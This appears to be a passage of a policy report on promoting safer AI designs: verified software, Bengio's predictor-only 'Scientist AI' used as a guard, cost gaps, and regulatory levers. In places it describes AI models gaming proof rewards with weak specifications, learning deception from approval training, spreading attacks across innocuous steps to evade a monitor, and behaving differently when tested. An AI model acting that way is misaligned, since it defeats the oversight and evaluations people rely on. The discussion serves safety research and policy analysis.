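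Commercial AI then improved faster than the programme had expected. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI for the project. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple as saying he had come to think he would probably select no team, because ordinary models would soon have most of the necessary skills. The agency moved the £18 million to mathematical tools that any AI can use.

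It also dropped the next round of industrial applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the plan was based on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, in which case a guarded system could have offered some of its benefits more safely. But companies did release such models, so the guarded system would have had to compete with products people already used.

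Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She now wants the programme to make society more resilient, starting with computer security. The programme has promised £22 million to eight projects that use AI to verify widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices.

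So far, the programme has mainly produced tools and models. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of the supply process and is now working with companies to apply them. The security projects have an encouraging precedent. In an American military programme of the 2010s, verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including in tests on a helicopter.

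The change of plan also changed the kind of technology the programme promotes. A gatekeeper would have replaced the usual way of deploying powerful AI, and it needed an agreement to restrict unguarded systems. Verified software protects people from attackers who use ordinary AI, so it is useful without an agreement, but it gives nobody a reason to stop using the riskier AI.

### Proofs are getting cheap

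Dalrymple was right that ordinary AI would soon learn to write proofs. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) report a preliminary experiment in which they asked AI systems to prove that programs met their specifications. The systems wrote the proofs in Lean, a programming language that can check them. Agents based on the general-purpose model Claude did best, followed closely by another system, Aristotle. Models specialised in writing whole proofs did much worse.

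Progress has also been quick. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to write programs with proofs for 12,504 specifications. The models succeeded with 82% of those in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, 44% in a verified form of Rust, and 27% in Lean, though the problems differed between languages. On the easier task of verification in Dafny alone, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

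In a harder Lean test called CLEVER, the AI must also turn an English description into a formal specification and prove it equivalent to one written by a human expert. It then writes a program and proves it correct. In the original study, the best systems completed one of the 161 problems. Sosso and colleagues tried newer AI agents, which completed up to 59.

Most of these problems are short exercises. Larger programs are harder because a programmer can choose a design that works but is very difficult to prove correct. *P³* (2026) therefore has the AI plan the program and its proof together and adds a set of test problems from real open-source software.

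### Specifications are still hard

The agents failed most of the CLEVER problems because of the specifications. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. When the starting material was sound, the best agent succeeded 96% of the time.

In its first run, Claude proved 59 of its specifications equivalent to the human ones. It attributed 66 of the failures to errors in the human specification, and judged in 22 others that both versions were reasonable readings of the English. Only four attempts ran out of time. Experts wrote the human specifications for small, familiar tasks, so errors are likely to be at least as common in specifications for a power grid.

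AI can also produce a proof that establishes almost nothing. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude with an earlier team's method on a set of simple programming exercises. The Dafny checker accepted 99.1% of the results, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof that referred to a separately written specification. That figure may understate how many proofs were meaningful, because a program can also include a meaningful requirement in its own code. But 94.7% included no requirement about the answer, so Dafny had checked only more basic properties, such as whether the program would eventually stop.

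Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which requires a link to the specification. Between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed tests the system had not been given. The most obvious cause is a specification that did not capture the task, though some of these failures may have other causes.

Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train their models on verification problems, because a proof has to cover every case, which makes it harder to cheat than a set of tests. But it is harder to cheat only if the specification is good. A model rewarded for any accepted proof could learn to choose easy requirements, just as it can learn to exploit weak tests.

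Ammann expects people to concentrate on checking specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. AI can also help with this checking, for example by finding cases where two proposed specifications disagree or where a specification can't be met. If a list is empty, no answer can satisfy the specification for its largest number. An AI can point this out, but somebody has to decide what the program should do in that case. Since AI companies are already making proofs easier to produce for their own reasons, public money will probably achieve more if it pays for better specifications.

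### Android's switch to a safer language

A guarantee can be useful even if it covers only one kind of mistake. Google's Android operating system is largely written in C and C++, languages that let a program write past the end of the memory reserved for its data. Attackers can use such errors to take control of a phone. The language Rust can do much the same job. It does not guarantee that a program does what its author wanted, but its compiler rejects most programs that could make these errors, and further checks stop others while the program runs.

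Google adopted Rust mainly for new code and left most of the old code in place. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's security flaws in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. Google didn't need a complete rewrite to achieve this, partly because old code tends to become safer as people find and fix its bugs, while new code brings new ones.

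Android had about five million lines of Rust by then, and Google had found one potential memory flaw in them, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The comparison overstates Rust's advantage because the Rust code is newer and there has been less time to find its flaws. But even if Google had missed 50 more, Rust's rate would be about a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

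The one flaw was in a program that decodes images. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it could have let an attacker run code on a phone remotely, but it never reached a public release. It occurred in "unsafe" code, where programmers turn off some of Rust's checks, for example to control hardware directly. About 4% of Android's Rust code is written this way. A separate defence in Android's memory system would have stopped anyone from exploiting it.

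Programmers had their own reasons to like Rust. Vander Stoep found that Android's programmers rolled back medium and large changes about a quarter as often as with C++, and that reviews took 25% less time. Biologists abandoned the weakened bacteria of the 1970s when the rules allowed it, because the bacteria were inconvenient, but Android's programmers would lose these advantages if they returned to C++. They could also switch gradually, because Rust and C++ can work together in the same product.

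Google chose which parts of Android to write in Rust, so these differences may not all be due to the language. Still, this is the best evidence that a partial guarantee can succeed in ordinary commercial use. The conditions were favourable because the specification was the same for every program, the compiler checked it automatically, and the safer product was no worse for its users. Advanced AI does not yet have a comparable specification that covers its most serious dangers.

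### An AI that only predicts

A different way to make AI safer is to remove its goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that an AI becomes an agent when it combines intelligence with goals and the means to act. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but only explain and predict. People could use it to do scientific research, guard against other AI systems, and help design more advanced AI safely.

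Ordinary language models learn to imitate human writing, and developers then reward them for answers that people like. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that both steps can produce hidden goals. A model that imitates people may also imitate their wish to survive, and one that seeks approval may learn to flatter or deceive.

The new design first changes the training data. Software would rewrite the sentence "this drug is safe" to say that a particular company claimed, on a particular date, that the drug is safe. The AI then has to estimate separately whether the drug is safe, by explaining why people said what they did.

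Suppose the drug is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The company would call it safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were not, so the company's claim raises the probability that the drug is safe only from 50% to 53%. An independent trial would report that the drug is safe 90% of the time if it were safe, but only 10% of the time if it were not, so a report of safety from the trial then raises the probability to 91%. An AI that only imitated its sources might repeat whichever claim appeared most often.

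The second change is to train the AI only on a fixed collection of data, never on the effects of its own answers. If developers published a predictor's forecasts of bank failures and then rewarded it for being right, it could learn to announce failures that frightened customers would bring about. A predictor trained only on past records gets no reward for causing a failure. It can still predict what its answers would cause, but training does not favour answers for their effects.

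Bengio and colleagues use these two changes in a mathematical argument for safety. They imagine all the predictors that training could produce and group them by how accurate they are. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most that training could multiply this share. Then the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most

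C × R

If a fraction R of predictors were dangerous and training made them C times more common, the probability of training producing a dangerous one would be at most R times C. With R at one in a billion and C at 1,000, that is one in a million. The researchers expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many false answers that fit together, and C to be small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern.

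The formula is sound, but the argument depends on two numbers that are very hard to measure. If each of 20 harmful steps had an independent 1% chance of passing a required safety check, all 20 would pass only once in 10^40 attempts. But mistakes in neural networks are often related, and one misunderstanding could let all 20 through. The argument also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or any agent that someone builds around the predictor.

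### LawZero's progress and funding

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI. It started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer (Campus Technology, *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, 2025). Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). After a grant from the Gates Foundation in August 2025, LawZero's total funding passed $35 million (Hemmadi, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, 2025).

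Its main published result is the safety argument of July 2026. That paper describes what the software for sorting claims from facts must do but does not supply a finished version. It also proposes experiments to test the assumptions. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate parts of the system at scale. Until those tests produce results, nobody can say how much worse a Scientist AI would perform than an ordinary model of the same size.

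### Turning a predictor into an agent

Companies may not want even an excellent predictor. They buy AI agents to write software, book travel and answer customers without waiting for instructions. A predictor that only forecasts what would probably happen leaves most of that work to employees.

Hatfield-Dodds adds that such a tool would soon become an agent. A user can ask it which action would best achieve an aim, have a computer carry out the answer, tell the tool the result and ask again. He calls the difference between a tool and an agent a "trivial for-loop", a few lines of code that repeat a step.

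Bengio and colleagues accept that people can build agents this way. In their design, the instructions to act are in ordinary code that people can inspect, and the predictor adds no hidden aims. This would be an improvement over an agent whose goals nobody can read. But it does not help if the user's aim is harmful, because an honest predictor would also give honest advice about how to achieve that aim.

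They respond to the demand for agents by proposing to use the predictor as a guard. Before an agent acts, the guard estimates how much the action would raise the odds of harm compared with not acting, and blocks it if the increase is too large. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) suggests monitoring the most advanced AI systems this way, and says that LawZero is also researching agents built on the predictor.

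A guard has to be very accurate to be convenient. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A guard that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones would stop 99 of the 100 but also block about 10,000 harmless actions. A company could reduce the interruptions by raising the threshold for blocking, but more harmful actions would then get through.

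The guard would also have to understand what the agent was doing. An agent might spread an attack over many steps that each look harmless, or exploit a security flaw the guard did not know about. A guard much less capable than the best agents could miss such attacks, so LawZero has to keep up with commercial AI even if it never sells a competing product.

In this role, the Scientist AI would be more a defence than a substitute. Companies would keep using the same agents and add a check that uses computing power and sometimes blocks useful work. Much of the benefit would go to outsiders whom the agents might otherwise harm, and anyone who wanted a dangerous agent could run it without the check.

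## What would make AI developers switch

A company that sells AI agents has little reason to replace them with a design that costs more or does less, even if the change would make outsiders safer. In spring 2025, several AI safety researchers argued online about whether anyone should try to change this. Abram Demski wanted a safer design ready for companies to adopt when their current models showed signs of danger. The design could be anything from a slightly modified version of today's language models to a system based on a new theory. He also suggested that developers stop rewarding models for long series of actions and build AI that works like a very good autocomplete for a person's thoughts.

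Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought it would be very hard to make such a design competitive, and preferred other ways of reducing the risk, which seemed more achievable. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another researcher, objected to the whole strategy. He thought people who hope to replace a harmful technology with a slightly less competitive one overestimate their influence, partly because the idea is so appealing.

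### An alternative in reserve

Greenblatt could be right about the market and Demski could still have a point, because an alternative can affect a company's decisions before anyone buys it. Suppose a company learns that its current design has a probability p of causing a disaster that would also destroy the company. If it keeps the design, it can expect to keep a fraction 1 − p of its value. If it switches to a safe alternative, it keeps a fraction k. Switching then pays if

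p > 1 − k

With no alternative, the company would keep none of its value if it stopped (k is zero), so it never gains by stopping, however serious the warning. If the alternative would preserve 70% of the company's value, the company gains by switching once the risk exceeds 30%. If it would preserve 90%, the threshold falls to 10%.

These thresholds are still far higher than society would want. If the disaster would also cost other people 100 times what the company is worth, society would want the company to switch to the 70% alternative at a risk of about 0.3%. A good alternative therefore leads a company to act on more warnings, but still far too few. The alternative also makes it cheaper for a government to order the switch, which may be its greater benefit.

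The calculation leaves out competitors. A company that switches alone loses customers to companies that keep the dangerous design, and it may barely reduce the risk of a disaster.

### What solar power proves

Gietelink Oldenziel asked for historical examples of people deliberately steering towards a safer but less competitive technology. Plastic billiard balls helped save elephants, but he thought this was mainly because plastic was far cheaper than ivory. He considered solar power the best example but still found it unconvincing, because it supplied only about 2% of the world's energy and he suspected that subsidies had contributed little to its progress.

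Oliver Habryka replied that solar and wind power had already greatly reduced the use of fossil fuels, and put the renewable share in the European Union at about 40%. His figure fits European electricity, whereas Gietelink Oldenziel's covers all energy worldwide.

Habryka has the better case on whether policy made solar power cheap, given the findings of Gerarden and of Kavlak and colleagues on subsidised demand. Gietelink Oldenziel's argument about displacement is stronger, because global fossil fuel use was still rising in 2025. He also argued that existing technology, such as nuclear fission, and direct remedies, such as geoengineering, have a far better record than new substitutes, but this is hard to defend for geoengineering, which nobody has tried on a large scale.

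Refrigerants are a better answer to his challenge than solar power. The world adopted replacements for CFCs that manufacturers expected to cost two to five times as much, but only because governments restricted CFCs. This supports a weaker version of his argument, that work on a less competitive rival may achieve less than the same effort spent on safeguards or regulation. Another participant in the discussion accepted this version.

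Another participant compared AI to explosives and medicines. Early users accepted dangerous products because they had nothing better, and switched once chemists had developed many alternatives, some of them both safe and effective. The same might happen with AI if people had time to try dozens of designs. But chemists could learn from explosions, and the participant worried that a serious enough mistake with AI would leave no chance to try again.

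### How far behind a costlier design would be

The cost of AI is falling so quickly that a large difference in price can amount to a fairly short delay. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. If a safer design always costs g times as much as an ordinary one for the same score, and the ordinary cost falls r-fold a year, the safer design trails by

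ln g / ln r

years. With r at 13, a safer design that costs ten times as much is about 11 months behind. Its customers pay what customers of ordinary models paid 11 months earlier. If it costs a hundred times as much, it is about 22 months behind.

The delay depends heavily on how researchers measure the fall in cost. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, examined the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices only roughly halved each year.

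| Yearly fall in ordinary cost | Delay if the safer design costs twice as much | Ten times as much | A hundred times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75-fold (a new score) | 2 months | 6 months | 13 months |
| 13-fold (average) | 3 months | 11 months | 22 months |
| 4.7-fold (two years later) | 5 months | 18 months | 3 years |
| About 2-fold (Zhu) | 11 months | 3.2 years | 6.3 years |

Other estimates vary even more: *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly price drops from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use more text to reason. If that continues, a buyer who can't afford the safer design for a task this year may not be able to next year either.

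Many buyers could accept an 11-month delay. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. A safer model at ten times the later price would still have been about 70 times cheaper than the best option of early 2025. A hospital that was satisfied with the earlier model might well pay that price for one it could inspect. Epoch AI also found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by up to a year, and people use them anyway for privacy or to save money.

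The same delay could be intolerable in a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI able to improve its own successors might quickly give one country a decisive advantage, so its rivals would fear falling even slightly behind. Faster progress would shorten the delay without making it less serious. If costs fell 1,000-fold a year, a tenfold gap would mean a delay of only four months, but the leader would progress as much in that time as it now does in eleven months.

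A company can't easily make up such a gap by spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A competitor whose design needed ten times as much computing would have to spend nearly $100 billion a quarter to keep up.

How much a delay matters depends partly on whether there is a race. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, American companies can accept a slower, safer design more easily than many of them believe.

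The gap may not close over time. The table assumes that both designs become cheaper at the same rate, but nearly all the research money goes to ordinary models. If the cost of ordinary models falls 13-fold a year and that of the safer design only 5-fold, a tenfold gap grows to 26-fold after one year and 68-fold after two. To close a tenfold gap in three years, promotion would have to make the safer design's cost fall 28-fold a year, about twice the rate of the fastest-improving technology in Roodman and Bye's comparison.

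### How much time there is

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks there is very little time. According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high, and would be "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In an interview with Patel that month (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three unless companies slowed down.

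If this chance stayed the same every year, which Christiano did not claim, the chance of getting through two years without superintelligence would be about 44%, and through ten years less than 2%. Weakened bacteria were widely available to biologists two years after the Asilomar conference. The phase-out of CFCs in rich countries took nine years, post-quantum encryption took ten years to go from the start of a competition to most web traffic, and solar power took six decades.

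If Christiano's forecast is right, a completely new kind of AI would probably arrive too late. Promoting measures that are nearly ready, such as keeping models' reasoning in readable text, could still help.

Other experts have expected advanced AI to take much longer. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but add that estimates have since become much shorter. With twenty years, even a slow programme would be worth funding. Since nobody knows which forecast is right, it makes sense to fund both kinds of work, and to spend large sums first on whatever could be in use within a year or two.

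AI might also speed up work on the alternative. One participant in the 2025 discussion argued that even unfinished designs are useful, because future AI systems could complete them, and people would have chosen the direction. This is a good argument for writing down promising ideas now. But people would have to trust the AI that completes the designs, even though they want a safer design because they don't trust AI.

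Christiano wants to gain time. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies should stop work on better algorithms "right now". He told Patel that the pause should last until companies can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. If he is right, another design would be very valuable, though there may not be time to build one.

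### Grants and purchases

Research grants are the simplest way to promote a safer design. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that provides grants and cloud computing for research on keeping AI under human control. Funding from donors and public agencies is small compared with commercial budgets. The $35 million that LawZero had raised by August 2025 would have paid for about eight hours of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

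Demski thinks funding is an easier problem for AI than it was for solar power, because developers know roughly what a training run of a given size costs. So a strong enough case for safety might persuade someone to pay for a large run. He is right about the cost of a run, but nobody knows how many designs will fail before one works.

A funder and its expert reviewers have to judge whether a proposal is likely to produce a safer system. Fairly frequent mistakes are tolerable, because a failed research project doesn't put a dangerous product into use. The other instruments reward finished systems, so they require a more reliable way to tell which systems are safer.

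A government can also refuse to buy AI that doesn't meet its conditions. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order shows that a government is willing to use its purchases to influence how a model behaves, although it was not about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation includes a safety condition for selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that this condition and the blueprint's outside audits depend on other steps that OpenAI does not spell out.

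For purchasing, the verifier would be a public testing agency or an auditor it trusts. The United States has the beginnings of such a system. Fortune (2026) reported that developers can voluntarily give the government an advanced model for up to 30 days before its release. But the framework reportedly covers only closed models and doesn't clearly define which models are advanced enough to qualify. Smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" models from the largest companies. A review designed around those companies' products could strengthen the lock-in that a safer rival has to overcome.

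An advance purchase promise is more useful for a product that doesn't exist yet. In 2009 donors promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease that met specified standards, which gave manufacturers a reason to expand production for poor countries. No government or company appears to have made a comparable promise for a safer AI design.

Such a promise would cost the buyer nothing if nobody succeeded, but the buyer would have to define success beforehand. For example, it could require inspectors to find 80% of the flaws that testers had deliberately trained into the model. The inspectors would have to be independent of both the seller and the buyer, who might otherwise reject a good product to save money. If the price of ordinary models fell 13-fold a year, a fixed offer would be 13 times as generous after one year, so the buyer should instead promise a multiple of what ordinary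 models cost at the time of purchase.

### Lighter rules, insurance and liability

Regulators could also require less of developers whose systems are easier to check. The European Union's AI Act does something somewhat similar. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, but it exempts open-source models from some of the paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. Anyone can inspect an open model's weights, though not necessarily understand them.

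Lighter rules help only if the normal rules are a serious burden. Suppose the American review delayed each release by the full 30 days, and a government exempted the safer design. With costs falling 13-fold a year, a 30-day head start would make up for the safer design costing about 23% more. If it cost ten times as much, it would need a head start of about 11 months.

Congress could create more substantial requirements. According to the consultancy EY, a bipartisan draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require outside audits, transparency reports and incident reporting for developers of the most advanced models. A later version could allow a shorter audit for systems with a machine-checked proof. The auditor would have to check that the proof's specification covers the dangers that matter, because otherwise companies would choose easy specifications to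 qualify.

An advantage of liability is that nobody has to decide beforehand which design is safer. Members of the European Union must apply a revised product liability law by 9 December 2026 that explicitly covers software, including AI. If a product is so complex that a victim would have great difficulty proving a defect, a court can in some cases presume one. This gives companies a modest reason to prefer a model whose decisions they can explain. But the law covers only certain harms to individuals, and the European Commission decided in 2025 to withdraw a separate proposal on AI liability.

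Under liability, a court checks whether a model was safe, but only after it has caused harm. An insurer has a reason to check earlier, because it will lose money if it misjudges the risk. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for an ordinary model that has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $50 million claim. A safer model that cuts the chance to 0.1% would reduce expected claims from $500,000 a year to $50,000. If the insurer passed on the full $450,000 saving as a discount, it would cover the extra cost of a safer model priced up to 45% higher. A safer model that cost ten times as much would add $9 million a year to the company's bill, far more than the discount would cover.

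Insurers also limit how much they will pay. The premium for a policy capped at $50 million doesn't cover damage above that amount, so it would be nearly the same for a model that might cause a $100 million accident as for one that might cause a global catastrophe. Some insurers have avoided the risk altogether. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use new standard wording to exclude harm caused by generative AI from their general liability policies.

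Advanced models can also notice when someone is testing them, which makes the job harder for all the verifiers. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that models already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants. If a government paid a premium for models that behaved well in tests, it might buy those best at recognising tests. Inspectors would need access to a model's training records and inner workings, which its developer may want to keep secret.

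### Restricting ordinary AI

Restrictions could give a safer rival a larger advantage than most of these rewards, depending on what the restrictions cover. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law to ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it as AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

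*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that, under the bill, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

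The approval process could favour safer designs, because a developer that could show how its system worked would be more likely to get approval. The ban would give safer kinds of superintelligence no such advantage, because it defines superintelligence mainly by what a system can do. It would treat a superhuman predictor with no goals of its own like a superhuman agent. This is reasonable if nobody can tell them apart, but it leaves investors with no reason to fund a safer kind of superintelligence unless they expect Congress to make an exception later.

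The White House has taken a much lighter approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord doesn't make ordinary models harder to sell, so it gives companies no reason to adopt another design. It could still help indirectly if the auditors learned to compare designs, a skill that both purchasing conditions and lighter rules would require.

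The government has also shown that it can act quickly against particular models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to end public access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. An intervention like this penalizes a company for a dangerous capability, but companies can't plan for it years ahead the way refrigerant makers could plan for the Montreal Protocol's schedule.

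### Why steering may need as much monitoring as halting

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that steering AI towards a safer design requires largely the same infrastructure as halting development, although people who favour steering often see it as milder and therefore easier to carry out. A government that wants developers to use particular safety techniques has to know what they are training, and it will hesitate to hold them back if it can't check that rival countries are holding back theirs.

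Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what a halt would require. Governments would ban training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing, and move large groups of AI chips into data centres where inspectors could monitor them. They would also track new chips from the factory and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Training is much easier to control than use, because developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train a leading model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few.

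Better algorithms gradually undermine a limit on computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, a model that needs 100,000 processors today would need only 100 in three years, which inspectors could easily miss.

Barnett's argument applies when a government has to force developers to switch. If the safer design is better for the developers who use it, they adopt it without inspectors, as Android's programmers did with Rust. He also makes an exception for governments that accept less certainty. Liability laws and reporting rules, for example, may not require anyone to monitor every training run.

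If developers have to be forced, regulators may need more information to make them switch to a safer design than to make them stop. Inspectors enforcing a limit on computing mainly need to know how many chips a company has and how long it uses them for training. To enforce a choice of design, they also need to know what the chips are computing, which companies guard more closely.

A halt and a search for a safer design can also conflict. A new design that needed much less computing would be easier to promote, but if it was also dangerous in the wrong hands, it would weaken the limit for everyone. And a ban on research into more efficient training could stop the work that would make the safer design affordable. Governments would need to exempt that work, and somebody would have to check that each project qualified.

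Much of this monitoring would be useful whichever policy a government chose later. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends building institutions, information channels and legal powers now while avoiding heavy regulation in the short term. Barnett similarly recommends tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them before anyone decides to halt. If he is right, money spent on inspectors and monitoring technology also helps the safer rival, because a buyer or regulator needs proof of how a developer trained its model.

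### When safety research speeds up the dangerous design

Most advances in AI safety can also make ordinary models more useful, whereas solar research did little to improve coal plants. The best-known example is training from human feedback, which Christiano helped to invent. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described an early version in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down.

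The method proved very valuable commercially. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Later that year the company used the method to train ChatGPT, whose success brought enormous investment into the industry. Critics therefore argue that safety researchers helped start the race they now want to slow down.

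Christiano replied in a 2023 essay that the method was so simple that others would soon have developed it anyway. He also argued that avoiding it would have led people to underestimate what language models could do, and progress would have been more abrupt when somebody discovered it. Both arguments are plausible, and they suggest that the research brought the boom forward by less than its critics think. But even a small acceleration matters more if there are only a few years left, as Christiano now fears.

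There is a similar argument about companies founded as safer competitors. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 as a non-profit counterweight to Google, and some of its employees left to found Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Both companies are now among the leading AI developers. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing grew from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in 2026, and that it has been growing faster than OpenAI's.

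Anthropic argues in its defence that a company has to work with the most advanced models to study their dangers, and that a leading company can influence the others. There is some evidence of influence. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within the next eight months. Any harm from speeding up the industry is harder to measure, because nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without Anthropic. In any case, a more careful company that sells the same kind of model is not a safer rival in the sense that solar power is, because its success gives competitors a reason to build more of the same models.

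Funders can reduce the problem by asking which design a piece of research would help more. Suppose a new technique cuts the cost of a safer design fourfold and that of ordinary models twofold. If the safer design was ten times as expensive as an ordinary model, it becomes five times as expensive. But with costs falling 13-fold a year, the technique also moves ordinary models ahead by a little over three months. If it helps both designs equally, the gap stays the same and dangerous abilities arrive sooner.

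Research on the readability of a particular new design is therefore better to promote than a general method for making models more obedient, which every company will want. The general method may still be worth funding if it makes ordinary models much safer, but its funders should count the acceleration it causes as a harm.
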